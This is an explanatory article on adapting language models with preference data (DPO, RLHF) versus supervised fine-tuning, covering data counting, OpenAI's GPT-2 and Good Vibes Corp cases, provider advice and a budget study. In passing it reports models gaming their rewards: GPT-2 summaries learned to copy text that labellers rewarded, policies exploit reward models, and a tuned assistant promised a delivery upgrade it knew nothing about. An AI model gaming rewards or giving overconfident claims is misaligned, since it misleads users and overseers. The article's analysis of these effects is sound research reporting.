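# Adapting a pretrained model to user-specific needs with preference data instead of large supervised datasets

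## Supervised and preference tuning, and how their data are counted

Preference tuning adapts a language model using comparisons. People mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training uses many of these choices to change what the model writes. Developers use it, for example, to give a general model a company's tone of voice or to fit it to one person's taste. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write or approve good answers and the model learns to imitate them. Choosing between two answers is usually quicker than writing a good one, so preference tuning has a reputation as the method for people with little data. The evidence for this is mixed. In some published cases a few comparisons were enough, but in others a few written examples worked better than hundreds of comparisons. Some of the disagreement arises only because "little data" can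 mean at least four different things.

### The model a developer starts from

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities, by training it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, today's leading models have more than a trillion parameters and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens.

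A base model has only been pretrained, and it only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since a document could plausibly continue either way. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been further trained to answer requests, and most developers start from one of these. Vendors use the terms loosely. For example, the code in OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) labels GPT-4.1 mini the "base model", although it already answers customers' questions quite well. The distinction matters when counting data because an instruction-tuned model has already been trained on a great many examples that someone else paid for.

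Further training can change every parameter, but that takes a lot of computing resources. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which takes less. It freezes each large weight matrix W and trains a small correction BA, so that the model computes with W + BA instead of W. B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and their product has the same shape as W. In GPT-3, a single matrix can have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million entries. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they have about 98,000 entries. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

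In one GPT-3 setup, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions then need about 354 gigabytes, including the original model, instead of 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. These savings make a separate model for each customer, or even each person, affordable. Thinking Machines found that when the corrections cover all the layers, LoRA matches full training in reinforcement learning and on small and medium SFT datasets. It falls behind when the dataset is too big for the adapter to hold. Those experiments did not include the preference method described below, but AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers that method with either full training or LoRA and tells customers that LoRA is sufficient for most uses.

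None of this reduces the number of examples a developer has to find. Thinking Machines found that a model learns the same amount from each example with LoRA as with full training.

### What imitation can teach

The data for SFT are demonstrations. A demonstration is a prompt x with an answer y that somebody wrote or approved as the one to imitate. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to the whole answer y after the prompt x. Training then lowers this quantity, averaged over the dataset:

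SFT loss = −log π(y | x)

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of this product, which makes it a sum with one term per token. For example, if the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.36 and the loss is 1.02 (all logarithms here are natural). If training raises the first two probabilities to 0.9, the product becomes 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.32.

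Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can push a model towards anything a person can write down. Because a demonstration specifies every token, it can teach a format or phrasing that the model would almost never have produced by itself.

The loss has no term for answers other than the demonstration. Probabilities over all possible answers add up to one, so when the demonstration becomes more probable, the other answers together become less probable. But the loss is the same whichever answers become less probable, and some bad ones may become more probable. Suppose a hotel wants warm replies and supplies a warm answer to a question about late checkout. A curt answer to the same question shares its subject, most of its vocabulary and its place in the conversation, so training on the warm answer can easily make the curt one more probable too.

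In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a small open model, OPT-350M, only on the preferred answers from a public dataset of human comparisons. The rejected answers still became more probable during training, along with the preferred ones, and sometimes ended up more probable than them. This is a single small model, and part of the rise is harmless, since the model was learning what dialogue looks like in general. Still, the result shows why a developer might want a way to mark an answer as bad. The paper's proposed method, also called ORPO, keeps the SFT loss and adds a penalty for the rejected answer.

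### From comparisons to a score

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). *Direct preference optimization*, OpenAI's documentation for its tuning service, gives an example about the weather in San Francisco. The chosen answer gives the day's high and low temperatures, while the rejected answer says only that it is not particularly cold. A human reader immediately recognizes a preference for detail, but the pair fits a preference for longer answers, or for temperatures in both Fahrenheit and Celsius, equally well. It takes more pairs to tell these preferences apart.

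To train on such marks, one needs a theory of how they come about. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends on the gap between their scores:

P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the two scores gives 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The model therefore allows for people who waver or make mistakes, which they do most when the answers are close. Because the probability depends only on the gap, adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it, which is useful later.

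A single scale is a strong assumption. It implies that preferences can be put in order, so OpenAI tells developers to keep their labels consistent, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. It also implies that everyone who supplied the labels shares the same scale. If one person likes jokes in a reply and another hates them, a single score fitted to both will land somewhere in between and suit neither. This is a minor problem for a company with one style guide, but a serious one for anyone trying to serve individual tastes.

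Before 2023 the standard procedure used the Bradley–Terry model in two stages. In the first, developers train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Write y_w for the chosen answer (the winner) and y_l for the rejected one (the loser). The reward model's loss is

reward-model loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

which is small when chosen answers score well above rejected ones. In the second stage the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise this quantity:

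average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model as it was before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model has moved from it. To compute it, one takes answers that the tuned model writes and averages log(π / π_ref) over them. It is zero when the two models are identical. Beta (β) sets the price of moving away.

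A reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the language model can learn to produce strange text that happens to score highly, or settle on a few stock answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works, but it requires training several models and generating text throughout training, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it as complex and often unstable.

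### How DPO does without the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found that the two stages can be combined into one. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the preference pairs.

Start with the second stage of RLHF and suppose the reward r is known. The best possible model then has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

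The formula multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Dividing by Z(x) makes the resulting probabilities add up to one. For a given prompt, substituting the formula into the quantity that RLHF maximises gives β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change the first term, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the maximum occurs exactly when π equals π*.

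The formula is no use for computing π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could conceivably write. But it can run backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Now put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model. Only the gap between two rewards matters there, both answers belong to the same prompt, and so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x). It cancels. The probability that a person prefers one answer to the other now depends only on the two language models, whose probabilities are easy to compute. Replace the ideal model π* by the model in training, π, and ask it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

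DPO loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

Each logarithm inside the brackets is a log-ratio, which measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since training began. The difference between the two log-ratios is the margin, and β scales it. DPO uses no separate reward model, and the language model generates no new text during training, so a DPO run is about as simple as an SFT run.

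However, the result is exact only if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes and there are enough pairs to determine the reward. With a small dataset, the loss directly constrains a few hundred answers. The effect on all other answers depends on how the model generalises from those, which the algebra does not guarantee.

### A worked example, and what beta does

At the first step of DPO, the tuned model is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and so is the margin between them. The modelled probability that a person prefers the chosen answer is therefore σ(0), or 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.693. If beta is 0.1 and, after some training, the chosen answer's log-ratio is +5 and the rejected answer's is −5, the difference is 10 and the scaled margin is 1. The probability is then σ(1), about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.313.

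A log-ratio of +5 means that the chosen answer is about 148 times as probable as before. If the answer has 50 tokens, each needs to become only about 10% more probable on average.

| Case | Beta | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Scaled margin | Preference probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | 0.1 | +5 | −5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 |
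| Both fall | 0.1 | −5 | −15 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 |
| Same change, higher beta | 0.5 | +5 | −5 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The margin also affects how strongly each pair changes the model. Rafailov and colleagues show that a pair's update is weighted in proportion to σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at the start of training and falls to 0.27 when the scaled margin reaches 1. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly get the most weight. When they removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

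In the third row of the table, both answers have become less probable, the rejected one more so. The loss is exactly as good as in the second row, because it depends only on the difference between the two. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where the chosen answers lose probability while the loss steadily falls. The lost probability has to go to answers outside the data, which nobody has compared with anything. This need not do harm, since another good answer may have gained instead. But in experiments with one prompt and one-token answers, where the chosen and rejected tokens were close in meaning, the tokens that gained most were often opposite in meaning to the chosen one. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the logarithm, whose shape makes the push against the rejected answer disproportionately strong. SFT doesn't have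 this weakness, because its loss can fall only if the demonstrations become more probable.

Beta sets how much the model must change before the loss gets close to zero. The model has changed by the same amount in the second and fourth rows, but in the fourth, where beta is 0.5, the loss is already close to zero, so further training would change the model little. A higher beta therefore keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model. Recommended values vary. OpenAI, which is winding down its tuning platform and has closed it to new users, allowed values from 0 to 2 and recommended starting around 1, although the sample job in its guide uses 0.1. Microsoft gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range.

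The right beta depends partly on how far the model has to move from the reference model. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) applied DPO directly to base models and got slightly better results in mathematics when they lowered beta from 0.1. They attribute this to base models' tendency to give an answer without any working. Producing step-by-step solutions therefore requires a large departure from the reference model, which a higher beta penalises more.

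A more common fix is to change the reference model. Developers first run SFT on the chosen answers, then use the resulting model as both the starting point and the reference for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues did this whenever they had no suitable SFT model, and OpenAI recommends it as the normal workflow. This complicates data counts, because many "preference" results also depend on demonstrations.

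### Four meanings of "less data"

A claim that a method needs less data can mean that it needs fewer examples, less human effort or money, less data from each user, or less data in total once shared and synthetic data are included. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

The simplest way to measure the data is to count examples, as Raghavendra and colleagues do in most of their experiments. With a budget of 10,000 examples, a quarter of them for SFT, they train on 2,500 demonstrations and 7,500 preference pairs. They count examples rather than annotation costs because companies rarely publish what they pay annotators, and prices for AI-generated labels keep changing. This is sensible, but it treats one pair as equal to one demonstration, even though a pair contains two answers and its label carries much less information than a written answer.

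The chosen answer in a preference pair can also serve as a demonstration for SFT. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) run SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO on the same pairs, so 1,000 pairs in their study are also 1,000 demonstrations. Raghavendra and colleagues, by contrast, never use a prompt in both stages. Two studies can therefore report the same number of examples but count them differently. OpenAI's tutorial adds to the confusion by demonstrating DPO with 500 pairs while advising thousands to tens of thousands for real use.

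When people call preference data cheap, they usually mean that it takes little human effort to collect. Rafailov and colleagues observe that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Microsoft says that many of its customers struggle to assemble a large SFT dataset but already have preference data from user logs and A/B tests (trials that show different users different versions). Neither argument implies that fewer examples are enough, since ten thousand recorded choices may cost a company less than two hundred answers from a specialist.

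Paying people for preference labels instead of demonstrations saves less per example than one might expect. The published estimates that Raghavendra and colleagues collected put a human demonstration at 50 cents to a dollar and a human preference label at 67 cents. For school mathematics, they used GPT-4o to produce the data and paid 0.23 cents per demonstration and 0.11 cents per preference label. A preference label therefore costs between about half as much as a demonstration and about the same. These prices are for fairly ordinary tasks. The gap could well be wider for tasks where only a doctor or a lawyer can write the demonstration, but judging the responses may also require a doctor or a lawyer.

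Replacing people with AI saves far more money than replacing demonstrations with comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human preference pair costs $1.30, dividing the crowdworker costs of an earlier project by the size of its dataset. To make synthetic pairs, they have one open model write both sides of the conversation and another judge the answers. These pairs cost about 1 cent each for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries, so a hundred dollars buys 76 human pairs or roughly 9,800 synthetic helpfulness pairs. Banerjee and colleagues report high win rates (the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge prefers the tuned model's answer) from as little as $200 to $400 of synthetic data. That is a small budget, but at their price for helpfulness it buys a large dataset of some 20,000 to 40,000 pairs.

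*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training on one example between 0.002 and 0.03 cents, at least a thousand times less than paying a person to annotate it. But cheap synthetic labels require someone to tell the AI judge what "better" means. A company can describe a tone of voice in a paragraph of instructions. This is much harder for a reader who knows which stories she likes but can't explain why.

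When a model is adapted to an individual, the count that matters is the amount of data per user. A service may need only a dozen comparisons from a new user to produce a decent personal model, because it has already collected thousands from other people and used them to learn how tastes tend to differ. Someone with a dozen comparisons and no such pool should not expect the same result.

Finally, the total includes all the data a method used, whoever supplied it. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) presents SSPO, which trained on 611 labelled pairs, 1% of the public UltraFeedback dataset. It often scored higher than methods such as DPO did with 10% of the dataset, or 6,113 pairs. But SSPO also used 20,786 ordinary answers without comparisons, and assigned provisional labels to them itself. In total it trained on 21,397 examples, three and a half times as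 many as DPO. SSPO is an excellent option for a developer who has many old support conversations and very few labels, but a developer with only 611 pairs can't use it because it also needs the unlabelled answers.

A full count of the data in every case would include the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. Nobody counts these, which is reasonable because both sides of any comparison include them. Leaving out the data used for instruction tuning is harder to justify. The models that SSPO started from had already gone through SFT on UltraChat, which also supplied SSPO's unlabelled answers, and a developer who starts with a base model has to find similar demonstrations.

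## Changing a model's tone with 5,000 comparisons in 2019 and 500 pairs in 2025

Tone seems well suited to preference tuning because most people can easily tell a warm reply from a cold one, and a company that wants warm replies rarely cares about the exact wording. OpenAI has published two cases, six years apart, in which preference data changed a model's tone. The first used 5,000 human comparisons and the second used 500 computer-generated pairs, so the amount of data needed seems to have fallen a lot. By the time of the second case, however, a developer could get much the same tone by asking the model for it.

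### Happier stories from GPT-2

GPT-2 was a base model, so asking it to be cheerful would probably have achieved little. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used comparisons instead. They further trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a collection of books, to prepare it for continuing stories. Then they gave it BookCorpus excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens, and it continued each one for 24 tokens, or about a sentence.

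A paid labeller read four continuations of each excerpt and picked the happiest. In a separate task, labellers picked the most vividly descriptive one. Offering four at a time saves effort, because the labeller reads the excerpt only once. To turn the picks into scores, Ziegler and colleagues trained a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula extended to four answers:

P(answer 1 picked) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

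Each pick places one answer above three others, so 5,000 picks contain 15,000 preference pairs. These pairs carry less information than 15,000 separate judgements, because the three pairs from each pick share a winner, but more than 5,000 ordinary pairs. The 5,000 figure is therefore not directly comparable with later counts of pairs.

The reward model then replaced the labellers. During reinforcement learning, GPT-2 wrote two million continuations, 400 for every human pick, and the reward model scored them all. A KL penalty kept the text readable. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the penalty's weight, beta, during training, aiming for a KL divergence of 10 in the happiness task and 6 in the description task. At 10, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) as probable under the tuned model as under the original, or roughly 1.5 times per token. When they removed the penalty in a test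 run, the model wrote repeated words and exclamation marks.

On 1,024 new excerpts, with three labellers voting on each, the model tuned on 5,000 comparisons beat the original 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The original model's three sample continuations are ordinary conversation, while the constable smiles in all three from the tuned model.

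More data hardly helped. Models tuned on 20,000 picks won only 52% and 53% of comparisons against those tuned on 5,000. For happiness, Ziegler and colleagues thought even 2,500 picks gave good results. It also didn't matter whether labellers judged only the original model's text or kept judging new text as training went on. That is encouraging for DPO, which normally uses a fixed set of pairs.

To explain why 5,000 comparisons were enough, Ziegler and colleagues point to earlier work in which a model trained only to predict text learned to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. Being able to tell a cheerful scene from a grim one helps a model predict the next word of a story, so GPT-2 had probably learned the difference already. The comparisons then only had to show which tone people wanted.

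The number of picks needed also depends on the target, since getting close to the best possible score is harder than writing text that people find happier than before. In a simulation with a smaller GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a program that rated the positivity of text. The model needed 20,000 to 60,000 simulated picks to do nearly as well as one trained directly on the program's scores.

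The 5,000 human choices were fairly inconsistent. Two labellers who saw the same four continuations chose the same one 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Two of the researchers agreed 62% of the time. The 5,000 also exclude the test questions that the labelling company used to find reliable workers and the answers it threw away. Ziegler and colleagues say that in a short training run this extra work can easily exceed the labelling.

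Ziegler and colleagues also report that labellers preferred the tuned model to a "supervised" one 77% of the time. Both models were versions of GPT-2 trained with reinforcement learning, and only the source of the reward differed. The supervised model's reward came from a classifier trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. The result suggests that a few thousand judgements about the task itself are more useful than a classifier trained on a similar task, since a happy moment in a novel doesn't read much like a good product review. The experiment didn't include a GPT-2 trained to imitate a few thousand happy sentences, so it doesn't show whether comparisons work better than demonstrations.

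A bug during the project showed that the reward model had learned more than cheerfulness from the labellers' choices. The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. One night the bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model learned to write fluent text that scored as badly as possible. By the time the researchers woke up, it was continuing every opening, however innocent, with explicit text.

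### Summaries that were mostly copies

Ziegler and colleagues also used the method to train GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. It worked less well there, even with up to 60,000 comparisons for each, twelve times as many as for the style tasks.

Labellers preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to the original model's for 96% of Reddit posts and 91% of news articles, and to human-written summaries for 96% and 84%. This worried the researchers, who looked more closely and found that the model was mostly copying. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. A program that simply copied the first three sentences of the source beat the model in 55% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 60% for news.

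This is partly because Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to mark down inaccurate summaries but not copied ones, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 and 29 of them accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained by SFT on human-written summaries. The SFT model paraphrased more but often got the facts wrong, for example by swapping names. The researchers also suspect that some labellers looked for copied sentences because this is much quicker than checking the facts.

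Unlike the style tasks, the summarization task included an SFT model, trained on far more than 60,000 demonstrations. Labellers preferred the preference-tuned model to the SFT model 97% of the time for Reddit and 80% for news. But they also preferred the three-sentence copying program to the SFT model, 97% and 89% of the time, so these figures mostly reflect labellers' preference for copied text. The SFT model scored higher on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with human-written summaries.

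Collecting more picks did not reliably help either. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 30,000 picks beat the one trained on 60,000 in 60% of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that data quality, rather than quantity, limited their results.

Anyone can tell whether a sentence is happy by reading it, but to judge a summary, a labeller also has to read the source, check each claim against it and decide what matters. Labellers who are paid to work quickly will find a shortcut, and the reward model then learns it. Judging a company's tone of voice is much more like judging whether a sentence is happy than judging a summary, at least as long as the labeller is asked only about tone.

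### Good Vibes Corp

In June 2025, OpenAI published a DPO tutorial about Good Vibes Corp, a fictional company that wants its customer-support assistant to be upbeat and polite and to end its replies with a friendly sign-off. The tutorial includes all the code.

It starts with ten customer questions about topics such as late parcels, broken products and gift wrapping. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 49 related questions for each, bringing the total to 500, including the original ten.

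Next, GPT-4.1 mini answered every question twice. Its instructions were to write the chosen answer as an "exceptionally energetic, outrageously friendly and enthusiastic support agent" and to make the rejected answer terse and factual, without empathy or politeness. For example, when a customer asks when a gadget will arrive, the chosen answer calls him an awesome friend and asks for his order number, using several emoji, while the rejected answer tells him to provide it.

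In the training file, each question comes with one neutral line in place of both instructions. This line identifies the model only as a customer-support assistant. Tuning is meant to make the model answer enthusiastically when given the neutral line, as it would with the longer instruction.

OpenAI trained the model on 400 pairs, checked its progress on another 50 and kept 50 questions for the final test. Training went through the 400 pairs twice in batches of eight, with beta set to 0.1, and updated the model 100 times.

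For the test, the larger GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 4. A pleasant reply with no obvious enthusiasm gets 2 points. A warm reply with at least one emoji, exclamation mark or upbeat phrase gets 3, and a reply with several of these plus clear empathy and proactive help gets 4. GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose from 2.525 before training to 2.975 after.

The tutorial shows the change with one pair of replies. A customer asks whether she can upgrade to faster delivery while her package is still being processed. The untuned model replies that this depends on the store's policies and asks for the order number or the name of the store. The tuned model opens with "Hi!", says it would be happy to help, and tells her there's a good chance that "we" can upgrade the delivery. The tuned reply is better because it is warmer and speaks for the company. But with one exclamation mark and no emoji,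 its tone is still far from that of the awesome friend in the training data.

### How much a gain of 0.45 shows

OpenAI uses the dataset to illustrate how DPO works, not to show how much data it needs, and recommends far larger datasets for real use. But people could cite the clear improvement from 500 pairs as evidence that preference tuning needs little data, so it is worth checking whether the results support that claim.

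The result comes from only one training run and 50 test questions. As printed, the code doesn't shuffle the questions before splitting them, so 49 of the 50 come from one of the original ten, about faster shipping. The average of 2.525 is also slightly odd because 50 whole-number scores can't produce it. Either the judge gave some fractional scores or the average covers a different number of replies. A shift from pleasant to mildly enthusiastic is still quite believable after 100 updates, but the exact size of the gain is much less certain.

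No humans took part in labelling or judging. One instruction defined the chosen answers, and another told the judge to look for nearly the same qualities. This can show whether the training had any effect, but not whether customers would like the result. The scale also mostly measures warmth. In the sample reply, the tuned model told a customer that an upgrade was likely, although it had no information about the company's deliveries. The untuned model's answer was duller but more careful. A real company might prefer that answer, and neither the pairs nor the judge would have revealed this.

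The choice of rejected answers was also strange. GPT-4.1 mini was already polite before training, with a score of 2.5, so DPO had no curtness to correct. Good Vibes Corp wanted to move it from pleasant to enthusiastic, yet every pair compared an enthusiastic answer with a rude one. Using the model's normal answers as the rejected ones would have matched the goal better and cost no more.

One comparison OpenAI didn't run is with a model trained by SFT on the 400 chosen answers alone, which would have been easy because those answers are also demonstrations. Without that comparison, the 0.45 isn't evidence that the rejected answers contributed anything. OpenAI's overview of its methods lists tone as a good use for both SFT and DPO and recommends doing SFT first, but the tutorial skips SFT to concentrate on DPO.

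The other missing comparison, with a prompt, matters more. GPT-4.1 mini wrote every chosen answer itself after a thirteen-word instruction, so it could already produce the tone before any training. The printed example, with its emoji, exclamation marks and offer to track down the gadget, would probably get 4 points from the judge. Good Vibes Corp could have put that instruction in its prompt instead of tuning the model. Tuning saves eight words per request, because the neutral line is that much shorter than the instruction, but the replies are apparently less enthusiastic than the prompted ones.

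Microsoft's teaching exercise *DPO Fine-Tuning the Adventure Works Trail Guide* has a similar gap. Its hiking assistant talks down to people who ask whether a trail is safe for them, and students correct its tone with 275 pairs. Microsoft argues that DPO suits cases where people know which response is better but not exactly what it should say. Many people experience taste this way, but somebody still had to supply 275 good answers for the pairs. The exercise gives no score after tuning because students are supposed to find out for themselves. It puts the untuned GPT-4.1 mini at 38% for appropriate tone and the larger GPT-4.1 at 72%, but the printed evaluation code doesn't measure tone, so these figures are best treated as part of the exercise's story. If they were real, switching to the larger model would fix more than half of the failures without any data.

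### Asking for the tone instead

OpenAI now gives much the same advice to its own customers. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company told developers that its newer models are much better at following instructions and formats. It wrote that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" and that fewer uses still required fine-tuning. A year earlier, OpenAI had compared fine-tuning to a tailored suit and an ordinary GPT model to one bought off the rack.

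A company closing a product has reasons to say that nobody needs it, and Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for building around models instead of retraining them. Still, outsiders in his article say similar things. The consultant Rinat Abdullin thinks fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with giving a leading model better context and tools. Laurie Voss, of the monitoring company Arize, thinks a small number of specialised companies are training models more than ever, while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model.

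The argument for prompting is especially strong for tone, because a developer can change one sentence of the prompt and see the effect immediately. With preference tuning, she has to make new pairs, then retrain and retest the model. Mistral AI, a French model developer that offers fine-tuning, generally recommends starting with prompts because they are faster and need fewer resources, but it also says that fine-tuning "works significantly better than prompting".

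A prompt can also be reused after a model is shut down. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one. On July 2 it also excluded those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. GPT-4.1 mini and all its tuned versions shut down on January 14, so a model tuned for a brand's voice on the last possible day would be available for about a week. Good Vibes Corp could paste its thirteen words into the replacement model's prompt. It could also keep its preference pairs, but would have to find another provider and pay for the training again.

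### Where developers can still buy preference tuning

Not all other providers have followed OpenAI. Google seems the most committed of the large ones. The sample job in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the service accepts datasets of up to ten million examples. Google recommends a beta between 0.01 and 0.5. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* strongly recommends one or two rounds of SFT on the chosen answers before preference tuning.

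Amazon offers DPO for three of its Nova models. AWS's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* lists brand voice among the reasons to use DPO and suggests starting with a beta of 0.1.

Microsoft also still offers DPO, but only for older OpenAI models. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, customers can use it with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family. For GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model on the list, Microsoft offers only reinforcement fine-tuning, in a private preview. For the open models on the list, it offers only SFT. Microsoft has extended fine-tuning support for two of the older models. According to the company blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), current customers can continue to train both.

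These four companies give very different advice on how much data to bring:

| Provider | Models for preference tuning | Recommended number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 models, existing customers only | Thousands to tens of thousands |
| AWS | Nova Micro, Lite and Pro | At least 1,000 |
| Google Cloud | Gemini models, including 3.5 Flash | At least 100 to 500 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models | Start with 50, then hundreds or thousands |

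The lower numbers are somewhat doubtful. Google's instructions for preference tuning refer readers to its page on supervised datasets, so the figure of 100 to 500 may have come from there. Microsoft gives its figure in a guide that mainly covers SFT, and adds that ten examples, the fewest its system accepts, won't noticeably change a model. None of the four companies publishes an experiment alongside its recommendation. These numbers are best treated as dataset sizes for a first attempt.

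Smaller providers now offer DPO in different ways. Together AI still runs DPO jobs for its customers and recommends the method for "polishing a model that already works". It advises running SFT first if the data are very unlike what the model learned in pretraining. Its training files use the same field names as OpenAI's, so the Good Vibes Corp pairs would need little or no conversion. Fireworks AI no longer accepts new jobs on its managed service, where customers could upload a dataset and leave the rest to the company. It now directs them to its Training API, where they run DPO from their own Python code on the company's hardware.

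Thinking Machines takes a similar approach with Tinker, its training service. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* recommends a beta of 0.1 and either a light round of SFT first or pairs made from the model's own answers. Good Vibes Corp partly used the second option. The model wrote both answers in every pair, but it was first given instructions that it wouldn't see again.

Developers without an OpenAI account can still use preference tuning, and with open models they can run it on their own hardware. However, the reason given in the tutorial is not enough to justify it.

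### When training can still beat a prompt

The usual reasons for tuning a model instead of prompting it concern scale. OpenAI notes that a developer can train on more examples than would fit in a prompt, and that shorter prompts save money and time on every request. Cutting eight words from a prompt saves almost nothing, but a support service that sends a twenty-page style guide with each of a million requests could save a great deal if a tuned model followed the guide as well. Training can also bring a small, cheap model up to the standard of a larger one on a narrow task, which might have been a sensible goal for the trail guide.

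Prompting and training also work together. Microsoft advises developers to find the instructions that work best and include them in every training example, especially if they have fewer than a hundred examples. The OpenAI tutorial instead removed the enthusiastic instruction from its training file. With so few pairs, keeping the instruction would have let the prompt produce most of the desired tone, and the training could have corrected whatever the prompt got wrong. For example, the prompted assistant might answer questions about gift wrapping well but sound too excited when customers report broken products. Pairs that prefer a calmer answer in those cases would teach the model something the original prompt left out.

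Even there, a developer who notices the problem can probably describe it in a sentence added to the prompt. Comparisons have a clearer advantage when people recognise the tone they want but can't put it into words. Neither OpenAI case tests this, because Ziegler and colleagues gave their labellers written instructions about what counted as happy, and Good Vibes Corp's whole brand voice began as a sentence in a prompt.

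## The same annotation budget spent on demonstrations or on preferences

Neither OpenAI case shows whether demonstrations would have achieved more for the same effort. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this in *Balancing the Budget*, using over 1,000 training runs to find the best way to divide a fixed budget of training examples between demonstrations and preference pairs when improving a base model on one task. With fewer than about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, it was better to spend a growing share on preference pairs, but spending everything on pairs worked badly.

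### Four tasks and five ways to split the budget

The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering questions helpfully, following precise instructions and solving grade-school maths problems. For each task, Raghavendra and colleagues tried budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. They spent 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget on demonstrations and the rest on preference pairs, then ran SFT followed by DPO. Most runs used the base versions of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B (8B means 8 billion parameters). The others used smaller models from the same families.

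For each task, the demonstrations and the preference pairs came from the same kind of source, either people or AI, so a difference in authorship can't explain the results. A program marked the maths answers and checked whether the model had followed its instructions. For summaries and helpfulness, GPT-4o compared the model's answers with reference answers.

Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone beat the mixtures. As budgets grew, mixtures with more preference data overtook it. On summaries, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with 25% for SFT (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 preference pairs) did about as well as 20,000 with 75% for SFT (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs), although the larger dataset had more of both. After the first thousand or so demonstrations, further ones apparently added very little on these tasks, at least when DPO followed.

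In maths, though, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone. The paper's conclusion recommends mixtures for budgets above 10,000 examples, but the better choice is less clear for budgets of 1,000 to 10,000.
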